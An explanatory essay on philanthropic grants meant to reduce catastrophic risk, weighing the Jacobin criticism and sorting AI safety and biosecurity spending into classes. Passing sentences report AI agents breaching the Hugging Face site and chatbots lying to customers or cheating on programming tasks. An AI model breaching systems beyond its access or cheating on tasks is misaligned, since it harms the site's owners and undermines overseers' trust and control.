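# Grants to reduce catastrophic risk: do PhDs and white papers count as results?

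## What long-term risk grants are and what critics say of them

Long-term risk grants are meant to reduce global catastrophic risks, which are risks of serious harm to people on a worldwide scale. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, which describes one fund devoted to these risks, gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. A nuclear war would qualify if smoke from burning cities cut harvests in countries outside the fighting. So would an AI system that did large-scale damage and that people could no longer correct or switch off. Existential risk is a narrower term for the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed one person in twenty would be a global catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover from it.

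Many of the donors come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Donors who aren't longtermists can also support these grants, because an engineered pandemic in the 2030s would kill people who are alive now.

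Some of the money goes to direct spending, which pays for a protective measure or service itself. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) mentions sewage testing to catch new diseases early. A good deal more goes to people who study the risks. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Redwood is the nonprofit that investigated a breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that also makes grants, works on nuclear weapons as well as AI and biotechnology. A nuclear grant might pay for a study of how crisis hotlines between rival governments fail. Funders also pay for fellowships, doctoral study and career changes. Much of this is field-building, or spending meant to increase the number or skill of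 people working on a problem.

### Who gives the money

The dominant grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its leaders acknowledged in *The Story Behind Our New Name* that for most of its history it worked as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. When it announced the new name, it also turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can support (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

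The Long-Term Future Fund pools many donors' money and lets a committee choose the grants, which tend to be small. Its *May 2021* (2021) report covers 27 grants averaging about $61,000. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that worries about suffering on an enormous scale ("s-risks"), runs a pooled fund in which three managers decide by simple majority. Its *CLR Fund* page lists 46 grants, at least eleven of them for degree courses.

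At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a panel of recommenders assesses applications and advises donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds of its own. Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to promise charity a share of what they make when they sell their companies, then helps them decide where to give it. Manifund is an online funding platform best known for regranting, in which a funder gives chosen individuals a budget to make grants from.

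### How funders choose a cause

Before they compare grants, effective altruist funders compare problems, and they use a test with three parts. Coefficient Giving defines importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness as the amount of philanthropic money it already attracts, and tractability as how much philanthropic funding can add to progress. All three are proxies for cost-effectiveness, the good done per dollar. Effective altruists often write the connection as a product:

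good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The terms on the right are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness, and the intermediate units cancel. Neglectedness is the easiest to calculate because it depends only on how much money already goes to the problem.

Lead poisoning, for example, contributes to about a million deaths a year, but before 2024 philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it, less than 1 percent of the funding for malaria. An extra $10 million would have raised funding for lead by roughly 67–100 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for malaria. There was also evidence that lead exposure could be reduced. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the food safety authority acted, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels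 had fallen by roughly 30 percent.

No follow-up study of that sort exists for grants to reduce catastrophic risk, so tractability is the difficult part of the test to apply to them. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the organization has come to put more weight on importance and neglectedness than on tractability. He explained that opportunities open and close unexpectedly, and that causes he and his colleagues had expected to be intractable surprised them.

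### The *Jacobin* article

In November 2026 the socialist magazine *Jacobin* published Jacob Davis's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*, an attack on this way of giving. The polemic is unusual because Davis accepts the movement's founding idea that charity is an investment in other people's well-being and that donors should look for a strong, measurable return. Davis thinks the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets in sub-Saharan Africa, is a good place to find one, but objects that the money has gone elsewhere. By Davis's count, more than half of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants by value went to long-term and existential risk, and most of that went to AI safety.

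Davis then argues that AI safety fails the funders' own test. In Davis's view, it is not tractable, because nobody has a robust technical road map to safe AI or looks likely to produce one soon. Nor is it neglected, since Anthropic, which presents itself as a leader in safety, has just offered its shares to the public at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Davis adds that much safety research, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and training on human feedback, has made AI more capable without making it safe.

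If the spending fails the test, it needs another explanation. Davis's is that the funding spreads money around a "self-selecting community" of researchers and activists through a "dizzying number of conferences, think tanks, and fellowships".

This criticism combines several complaints that need different evidence. A closed circle of friends could still invent the air filter that stops the next pandemic, and a grant could do a lot of good that nobody can ever prove. All the research could also be excellent and bed nets still be a better use of the money. The criticism is therefore easier to assess as four separate claims, each put as strongly as a careful critic could, which in places means going beyond what Davis wrote.

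### Four claims

*The money buys outputs, not outcomes.* An output is what a grant produces, an outcome is what others do because of it, and impact is the change in risk that follows. If a grant pays to test lamps whose ultraviolet light kills germs in the air, the output is a paper on how quickly the lamps clear a virus from a room. If a standards body then adds the lamps to its rules for hospitals, that is an outcome, and the impact is that the next airborne disease spreads more slowly. Funders call the stated chain of steps from grant to final goal a theory of change, and critics say most grant reports give evidence for only the first step and assume the rest. Even good figures tend to cover only the early steps. Berger reports that over 80 percent of the scholars from MATS, a research fellowship that Open Philanthropy supported from 2019, went on to work in AI safety and security. That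 figure measures career choices, and the risk from AI could have risen or fallen in the meantime. The critics' strongest example also comes from Berger. Open Philanthropy paid for field-building in biosecurity before COVID-19, but by his own account the world's response was still "deeply suboptimal" and most of the necessary reforms have not followed. If Davis is right about AI capabilities, some grants have had harmful outcomes, which is worse than having no outcome.

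*Nobody can show that it works.* To know what a grant achieved, a donor has to know what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Bed-net researchers can compare villages with and without nets. Researchers can't make that comparison for nuclear war because there is only one world, and a catastrophe that doesn't happen leaves no evidence of who prevented it. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1 percent and a programme halves it. Ten years will pass without the disaster about 95 percent of the time if the programme worked and about 90 percent of the time if it did nothing, so a donor learns almost nothing from a decade without one.

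The funders' philosophy makes the difficulty worse. They practise hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants will fail because a few large successes may justify the whole portfolio. Open Philanthropy said it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail". If each grant has a 5 percent chance of a big success, a run of twenty will contain no success more than a third of the time. Twenty failures in a row would therefore not discredit the strategy, and a critic may fairly ask what results would. In 2022, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* reported that the website of the FTX Future Fund, the longtermist fund of the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, warned that many of its bets would fail but did not set out what success might look like. People close to this work can be just as critical. One commenter on *Review of past grants*, an Effective Altruism Forum post complaining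 about a $100,000 grant for a video game, begged donors not to expect anyone who directs money to the long-term future to provide analysis as rigorous as that of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that recommends bed nets, because "such analysis does not exist".

*It circulates among insiders.* The crude version of this criticism is an accusation of cronyism. Davis's article comes close to making it, and includes a photograph of Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of FTX and whom Manifund recently hired. The better version doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, told MIT Technology Review that a few key funders with a particular ideology select, "consciously or unconsciously", for the ideas that resonate with them, and that researchers learn to speak the language to move up. After some years the experts agree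 with the funders, but this is weak evidence that the funders were right, because people who disagreed left for other work. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, who studied effective altruism as a philanthropic practice, found that claims to technical and scientific expertise are central to how its members justify their giving, so it matters a good deal who counts as an expert.

Critics can find some support in the grant lists. In December 2021 the managers of the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund paid $7,000 for a consultant to help a student transfer to a better university, citing the student's "strong commitment" to the Center's mission. Earlier that year the Long-Term Future Fund had applied for $1–1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which would have passed money through one funder to another within a small community. Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*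 (2024) makes the harshest form of the charge, that the movement has been intellectually captured by the economic interests of billionaires and of people with PhDs who need research posts. Some of the donors also have large stakes in AI companies.

*The money would do more good spent directly.* This claim does not depend on the other three. Berger puts the cost of saving a life through well-studied health programmes at around $5,000. The Center on Long-Term Risk once gave a doctoral student in computer science $100,000 in scholarships, which at that price would have saved twenty people. The student's research therefore has to do more good than saving twenty lives, which the health programmes would almost certainly have done, and its benefits are much less certain. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru made a moral version of the argument to MIT Technology Review, objecting to people who pull billions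 of dollars into science-fiction scenarios "while people are starving". Critics who take the catastrophes seriously can make the argument too. Someone who fears a pandemic could spend the money on protective equipment and air disinfection now instead of on another white paper.

### The funders' answer

Funders accept much of this criticism but dispute the conclusions critics draw from it. Relatively few people work full-time on these risks, so someone has to train and employ more of them before there is much else to fund. Berger argues that the first dollars given to a neglected field are especially effective. He gives the example of housing, where Open Philanthropy began backing the movement to build more homes in 2015, when politicians showed little interest. Ten years later, California legalized apartment buildings near frequent public transport. Coefficient Giving expects some grants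 to achieve nothing and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good. When its staff cannot measure the final goal, such as a lower probability of bioterrorism, they set intermediate goals and use their judgment to compare and rank grants. Coefficient Giving assesses neglectedness by counting philanthropic money, and argues that competition leads companies to underinvest in safety because they collect the rewards of new technology while other people bear the risks. If so, Anthropic's valuation is a poor measure of spending on safety. Olvera, who defends the movement from within, answers the charge of insularity by saying that many people now join AI safety because they care about AI rather than through effective altruism, and that most of them work on concrete matters such as computer chips and cybersecurity. Funders also deny that they have abandoned direct spending. In 2026 Coefficient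 Giving committed $1 billion to GiveWell, though *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* describes the grant as "a one-off surge, not a new steady state".

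## Finding out what the money buys

Anyone can check the figures in the *Jacobin* article, because Davis took them from the *EA Grants Database*, a public website that gathers the grant data major effective altruist funders publish. Jacobin reported that Coefficient Giving granted roughly $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that, or 58 percent, went to long-term and existential risk, and about $150 million went to global health and development. The database's creator updates it with a script and relies entirely on the funders' own data, so any grant they leave out is missing there too.

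Coefficient Giving's own records give nearly the same total. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds AI safety, counts the grants on the pages of two Coefficient Giving funds. For 2025, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund lists 43 worth $85.0 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports another $65 million for biosecurity, which brings the total to $474 million. Changes to the records may explain the $16 million gap between the two totals. In the second half of September 2026, the Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified grants. With the older figure, the sum is $486 million.

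The $840 million is less reliable. According to Berger's letter for 2025, the organization gave over $1 billion, so the public list is missing at least $160 million. If the total was $1 billion, the long-term share was between 49 percent, if none of the missing money went to long-term risk, and 65 percent, if all of it did. Some of it probably did, because Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, which is more than the whole AI fund lists for that year. More than half is a good guess, but it can't be confirmed from the public records. Davis also wrote that the long-term money went "overwhelmingly" to AI safety. The AI fund accounts for about two-thirds of the $490 million. The Opportunities Fund also supports some AI work, and counting all of its money as AI spending would raise AI's share to 84 percent.

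These figures are already out of date. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

### Totals by funder

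Several newer funders have joined the ones already described. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and the Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund fills urgent gaps, while Schmidt Sciences mostly supports academic research. Lightcone Commons lets several donors use the same panel of evaluators. BlueDot Impact began as a training organization and now also makes small grants. A German investor pays for the GTR AI Safety Fund. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026.

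The table gives the bulletin's totals as of November 1, 2026. They cover AI safety, except that Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure includes the whole Opportunities Fund. A dash means the bulletin has no figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | – | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M |
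| Macroscopic | $30M | – | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | – | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $4M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | $100M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45M |
| BlueDot Impact | almost $0 | 17 very small ones | $11M |
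| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | – | about $10M |

The 2025 column totals about $566 million, 72 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. The 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion, but some money appears in two rows and the forecasts are rough. In August, an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) listed Longview at $350 million for the year and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $30 million.

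### Seven classes of spending

These totals don't show what the money pays for. Coefficient Giving reports technical research, security and field-building as one sum, so an outsider has to sort through the grant records. The most convenient collection is Trace, a database of AI safety funding that Manifund launched in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* reported over 4,500 grants, all of which users can download. But Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause tags and may have made mistakes. The tags also don't distinguish a doctoral scholarship in AI safety from a computing cluster for the same cause.

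Seven classes cover most of what these funders buy. The table applies them to grants that Manifund's regrantors made between April 2025 and June 2026. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists all 146 grants, worth about $2 million. The last column sorts the twenty largest projects, which received about three-quarters of that money.

| Class | What belongs in it | Example | Top 20 Manifund projects |
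|---|---|---|---|
| Study and career support for individuals | Degrees, fellowships, training, living costs during a career change | £39,180 for a master's degree in philosophy of science | $210,000 (14%) |
| Research groups | Salaries, computing and other costs of technical research | $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an AI safety group in Sydney | $460,000 (30%) |
| Policy research | Reports and analysis on what governments, companies or society should do | $365,000 to Forethought, which studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI | $365,000 (24%) |
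| Advocacy and politics | Campaigns for laws, treaties or candidates | $10,000 for a campaign for a US–China AI treaty | $0 |
| Events and community | Conferences, meeting places, online forums | $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong | $185,000 (12%) |
| Journalism and public communication | News, films, videos, explainers | $100,000 for a feature film about humans gradually losing power | $315,000 (21%) |
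| Physical or technical protection | Equipment and working safeguards | $2,000 for software to detect malicious use of AI models | $0 |

The table classes each grant by what it pays for, whatever the recipient is called. A training programme goes under study and career support because it produces people with new skills. The $70,000 grant to the Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship goes under communication, despite the fellowship's name, because it pays people to write about AI for the public. Moving it to study and career support would raise that class from 14 to 18 percent. Forethought is harder to place because it does broad strategic thinking rather than drafting policies. Counting it as a research group would raise that class to 54 percent. A $50,000 grant for philanthropic advice fits no class well and is listed under community.

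Many organizations do several of these things at once. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) handles a similar problem by giving ranges. It assigns each of the 89 organizations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported to one or two causes. The minimum for AI, $28.2 million, counts only organizations that clearly worked mainly on AI. The maximum, $30.6 million, adds the full grant of every organization that did some AI work. The estimate is the midpoint, $29.4 million, or 86 percent of the fund's money. Biosecurity got about $2.6 million, and catastrophic risks other than AI and disease got about $161,000. The same method works for the seven classes. For example, a grant to a think tank that also lobbies would count towards the maximum for advocacy but not the minimum.

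### A worked example

The Center on Long-Term Risk's fund paid out thirteen grants between January 2024 and March 2026, few enough to sort by hand. Five (38 percent) are labeled "Study" and eight are labeled "Research".

The fund pays in pounds, euros and dollars. At $1.28 to the pound and $1.08 to the euro, the thirteen grants total about $179,000. The five study grants make up about $147,000 of that, or 82 percent. Degrees cost far more than the fund's research projects, several of which received $3,000 or less.

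Doctorates are a smaller part of the spending. One grant paid for the final year of a PhD on the moral psychology of animals and digital minds, and another paid for a DPhil (an Oxford-style doctorate) on machine learning and multi-agent safety. Together they make up 15 percent of the grants and 20 percent of the dollars. Two anonymous students also received $60,911 for university courses that the fund doesn't name. If both were doing doctorates, doctorates' share of the dollars would be 54 percent.

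All thirteen grants went to individuals, so a critic could fairly call the research grants stipends too. That would raise the share of PhDs and stipends to 100 percent on both measures, so it helps to decide what counts as a stipend before calculating the share.

Nine long-term risk grants in Open Philanthropy's records from around mid-2025 show how the method works for a large funder. They aren't a random sample, so the percentages may not represent all 232 grants from that year.

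| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI: general support | $4,132,488 |
| University of California, Berkeley: computing for AI safety research | $2,587,634 |
| Berkeley's InterACT Lab | $775,000 |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign: AI risk | $615,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI: field-building | $441,613 |
| University of Chicago: existential risk fellowships | $244,728 |
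| Berkeley: a training camp on attacking AI systems to find their flaws | $100,000 |
| InterACT Lab, through another charity | about $59,400 |
| Prizes for an AI safety competition | $20,000 |

The Chicago fellowships and the Berkeley training camp are study and career support. They make up 22 percent of the grants but only 4 percent of the roughly $9 million. Students probably receive a larger share than this, because university research grants often pay doctoral students. The Center on Long-Term Risk once gave the University of Michigan $251,060 under the label "Research", and part of it paid for a graduate student. If all of the Illinois grant and both InterACT grants went to doctoral students, support for students would make up 56 percent of the grants and 20 percent of the dollars.

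### What one large grant does to the shares

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It plans to use AI to speed up theoretical research and to test the results in experiments. Adding this grant to the nine above lowers study and career support only slightly as a share of grants, from 22 to 20 percent, but reduces its share of the dollars from 4 to 0.2 percent.

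A nine-grant sample exaggerates the effect, so the same calculation is repeated here for a whole year. By mid-October 2026, the pages of Coefficient Giving's AI and Opportunities funds listed 88 grants for the year, worth $286.9 million. Adding Resolution, which was not listed, raises the total to $446.9 million and cuts every other grant's share of the dollars by 36 percent. If study and career support had made up 20 percent of the listed dollars, its share would drop to 13 percent even if no scholarships were cancelled. The pages also did not list an award of more than $70 million to Redwood Research or $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

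Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million of the grant is the base and that the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. If the group received only the base, the 20 percent in the example would fall to 15 percent.

BlueDot Impact has the opposite effect. It made about 1,250 grants in the first ten months of 2026, mostly of a few thousand dollars. If these are combined with Coefficient Giving's 88 listed grants, BlueDot accounts for 93 percent of the grants but only 3 percent of the dollars. A critic who scrolls through grant lists will therefore see mostly small payments to individuals, even though most of the money is in a few large awards. The number of grants is still useful as an indication of how many people the funders are drawing into the field.

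### Ways to get the sums wrong

Regranting makes it easy to count the same dollar more than once. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund had received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Adding up Tallinn's donations, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants and the Long-Term Future Fund's grants counts that money three times, for a total of about $2 million. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it had around $3.7 million left. *Closing the LTFF* explains that most of it would go through the first round of Lightcone Commons and the rest would seed the Transformative AI Fund, so that money may now appear in the records of three funders.

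Money in joint funds can also be counted twice. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund with public and private backers. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million. OpenAI separately announced its contribution of about £5.6 million, which is already part of that total. Counting money once, where the final recipient spends it, is the safest way to find out what it buys. Counting it at the source is better for finding out how far a field depends on a few donors. Moskovitz, for example, funds Coefficient Giving and also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

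Commitments and payments can also differ widely. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. Epoch's latest award from Coefficient Giving is $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year if the payments are even. Stan reported a $36 million grant to Redwood, which is about half of the more than $70 million over two years that Coefficient Giving announced, so the two figures may describe the same award. Recommended grants are even less certain than commitments. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for a researcher after objecting to his public statements. A total for one year should therefore count only payments or only new commitments, and be labelled accordingly.

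Grant labels need checking against the grants' descriptions. Open Philanthropy filed $134,198 for economics PhD fellowships at Dartmouth under "Effective Giving & Careers". A search for doctorates in the AI category would miss this grant, while a search across every category would find it but might wrongly add it to spending on catastrophic risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk made two payments to people who were about to join it as fellows and filed them under "Research", though both could equally count as career support.

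The public database lists 700 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, worth $30.6 million, but the fund's payout chart shows 823, worth $35.5 million, so about one grant in seven is missing from the database. EA Funds, which runs the fund's successor, says it will leave a grant out of the database if it and the recipient agree that the work needs privacy, but will include it in aggregate reports. Some omissions are less deliberate, such as those in BlueDot's public list of small grants, which had 851 entries when its headline count was 1,181. The missing grants could differ from the listed ones, since sensitive policy work is more likely to be kept private than a master's degree.

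Estimates fill some of these gaps, but they can't be sorted by what the money bought. Trace estimates the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's giving at $47 million, and only 9 percent of that consists of individual grants.

### Weiss-Blatt's billions

Critics' totals need the same checks. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture, has spent years mapping the organizations that warn about AI. Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had together put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, cited her work when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Her October 2026 map puts the money at nearly $3 billion.

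The size is plausible. Trace contained $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at its launch in August and $3.5 billion by November 1, from more than 800 funders and with dated grants going back to 2007. But a total of that kind covers many years, and $3 billion is more than five years of giving at the 2025 rate of about $566 million. The total also depends heavily on how the compiler counts multi-year awards and conditional money, and on whether a gift from Tallinn is counted again when another fund passes it on. Grants listed on the FTX Future Fund's archived website need particular care, because FTX collapsed in 2022 and grants promised before then may not have been paid.

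A correct total still wouldn't support Sacks's argument. According to Fortune, Weiss-Blatt documents hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, but the $1 billion was for studying or reducing the risk, which is much broader. It would include Resolution's $160 million, which pays for alignment research. Estimating how much donors spend on changing public opinion requires totals for two categories, advocacy and politics, and journalism and public communication. Among Manifund's twenty largest projects, these categories together received 21 percent of the money, all of it for communication. Applying that percentage to $3 billion would be a mistake, because Manifund's regrantors handle small sums and Coefficient Giving's large awards are quite different. Election spending is even harder to find in grant lists, since donors can give directly to candidates and political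 committees.

### How well "PhDs and white papers" fits

The first half of the phrase fits the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund well, since study took 82 percent of its recent grant money. The phrase fits Manifund's regrantors less well. Study and policy research together got a little over a third of the money in their twenty largest projects, and the regrantors spent nearly as much on films, blogs and other communication as on Forethought's research.

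Coefficient Giving matters most because of its size, and the phrase describes many of its grants but probably not most of its dollars. Resolution, Redwood, Epoch and Tsimerman's institute account for at least $308 million in 2026 commitments, or up to 31 percent of the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI work this year. All four are research groups, and they will spend much of the money on salaries and computing. They will also produce papers, so a critic who objects to funding research of any kind would object to these grants too. Hardly any of the grants sorted here pay for physical or technical protection. Some of the $150 million for biosecurity may go to it, but Coefficient Giving's announcement doesn't break that sum down.

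## Tracing how research could lower a risk

The largest recent grants pay for research groups, and research lowers a risk only if other people act on it. A researcher must reach a finding, and somebody with the power to act must learn of it and make a different decision because of it. That decision must then make a catastrophe less likely or less harmful. If any of these steps fails, the grant does not lower the risk, even if it produces knowledge.

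Each link needs its own evidence. The table returns to the example of the germ-killing lamps.

| Link | Example | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How quickly do the lamps clear a virus from a hospital ward? | A decision depends on the answer, and nobody has it yet |
| Finding | The lamps clear most of the virus within minutes | Other laboratories get the same result in real rooms |
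| Someone able to use it | A committee that writes ventilation rules for hospitals | The committee has the authority, and its members have read the study |
| Changed decision | The new rules include lamps | Minutes show that the study changed members' minds |
| Lower probability or smaller harm | Fewer people catch the next airborne disease | Wards with lamps have fewer infections than similar wards without them |

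A donor can check some of these links before paying. If an applicant can't name anyone who would use the finding, the third link is weak. The last link is the hardest to check, and how hard depends on the type of protection. Lamps reduce the harm from any airborne disease, so researchers can test them in an ordinary flu season. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is meant to make an engineered pandemic less likely, but such attacks are too rare for researchers to measure whether screening reduces them. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often screeners catch testers who order dangerous sequences.

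A chain can be unlikely to hold even when each link is likely to. If each of the four links after the question has a 70 percent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones held, the whole chain has a 24 percent chance. The same arithmetic can show where a little more money would help. If the committee has only a 20 percent chance of reading the study, paying someone to brief its members might double that chance, which would double the expected value of the grant.

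### Longview's test

Longview Philanthropy made a version of this exercise a condition of grants from its Emerging Challenges Fund, a pooled fund open to the public. It asked whether each applicant had a "legible theory of change". Grantees needed a transparent, public case for how their work would have an impact, and that case had to appeal to a wide range of donors.

An applicant could pass this test with a false argument. Publishing the argument lets outsiders look for its weak steps, but a simple story may appeal to more donors than an accurate one. The general procedure in Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* comes closer to testing those steps. Staff ask what the key premises are, what would happen without the grant and why it might fail. Their written recommendation includes the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of its effects. At later check-ins, they compare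 the grant's performance with what they expected.

Outsiders don't see most of this, because the reports on Longview's private funds go only to donors. The public fund was small and is closing. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, the fund has granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022, far less than Longview gave to AI safety in 2025 alone. Longview says that a public fund takes sustained attention and that its own strength is advising major donors, and it doesn't report any problem with the test.

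### Why a donor might pay for research

Bed nets are a good purchase because scientists found out long ago that mosquitoes carry malaria. Nobody has an equivalent remedy for AI systems that are much more capable than people. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes that aligning models whose actions people can no longer understand is an unsolved problem. Until a remedy exists, a donor who worries about such models can pay for research or for political efforts to slow AI down. This argument for funding research is much weaker for pandemics, since protective equipment and air filters already exist.

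Research can also show which remedies not to pursue. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi modelled alignment as a group of agents, including people, who must roughly agree on a list of objectives. Nayebi proved that once the group or the list is large enough, no amount of computing power can remove the work of reaching agreement. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" in an AI is intractable and that people will have to agree on a shorter list of priorities. A funder could use this result to turn down a proposal to encode all human values.

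There is also an economic argument, which is that markets supply less of this research than would be worthwhile. A published finding is a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and that it is hard to make the people who benefit pay. A company that financed the lamp study would bear the whole cost, while every hospital and rival manufacturer could use the results.

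The public-good argument doesn't cover everything called safety research. Companies have a commercial reason to stop their chatbots from lying to customers or cheating on programming tasks, and Leike describes Anthropic doing such work on its own models. A donor who pays for the same work may only be saving a company money. The argument is strongest for research that mainly benefits people outside the company, such as methods for checking a developer's claims.

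### What a study is worth

Research can also pay when remedies exist but nobody knows which one to buy. Suppose a health agency can afford one of two defences against a disease. They cost the same and only one of them works. If the agency guesses, it has a 50 percent chance of choosing correctly. A $1 million study would raise that to 70 percent. If a working defence is worth V, the study pays for itself when

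0.7V − $1 million > 0.5V, or V > $5 million.

The calculation leaves out the price of the defence because the agency buys one either way. The study can help without settling which defence is better, and in this example it still leads the agency to the wrong one three times in ten.

The study's value also depends on the third and fourth links. If the agency has only an even chance of acting on the study, and otherwise guesses, the study raises the chance of a correct choice from 50 to 60 percent. The working defence then has to be worth over $10 million to justify funding the study. If the agency would choose the same defence whatever the study found, the study has no value for this decision.

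An agency with more money could also skip the study and buy both defences. Suppose a working defence is worth $20 million. If each defence costs $3 million, buying both leaves a net benefit of $14 million, while paying for the study and one defence leaves an expected $10 million. If each costs $9 million, buying both leaves $2 million, while the study and one defence leave an expected $4 million. Research is therefore more useful when buying the wrong defence is expensive than when defences are cheap enough to try them all.

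### Ord's argument about timing

A donor also has to decide when to fund each kind of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argues that early effort should go mainly to choosing a direction and building up the field, with most work on specific risks coming later. He gives one reason for waiting and four for starting early.

The reason for waiting is *nearsightedness*. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to prevent it. Someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safer and then learn that a different risk mattered more, that regulation would have worked better or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

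*Course setting* means finding out whether the current direction is wrong and changing it if it is. It is worth more early on because every later year of work benefits. Ord imagines a movement that trains many specialists in one risk when it needs people with more general skills. If somebody notices this early, fewer people train for the wrong career.

*Self-improvement* covers lasting, low-upkeep gains in what a person or organization can do. Ord's example is a university degree, which is more useful early in a career because there are more years left to use it. An organization can improve itself by becoming more efficient or less likely to collapse.

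*Growth* means using effort now to get more effort later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruiting can do better, because some recruits recruit others. Ord suggested that an early hour of movement building could lead to a hundred extra hours of work. He expected growth to level off once the most interested people had joined, and warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

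Ord calls the last reason *serial depth*. Some research has to happen in order, just as builders have to finish the ninth floor of a skyscraper before they start on the tenth, so adding people at the end won't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this reason because he didn't know how many years of lead time such research needs.

Ord's argument fits some grants much better than others. In his terms, a doctorate is self-improvement, a fellowship for newcomers is growth, and a report on which risks deserve attention is course setting. A technical project on one approach to alignment is direct work, and by his reasoning most such work should have waited. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, gives a new field academic credibility or helps it to attract money and people. The numbers are Ord's own judgments, and he called for more research to make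 the argument quantitative.

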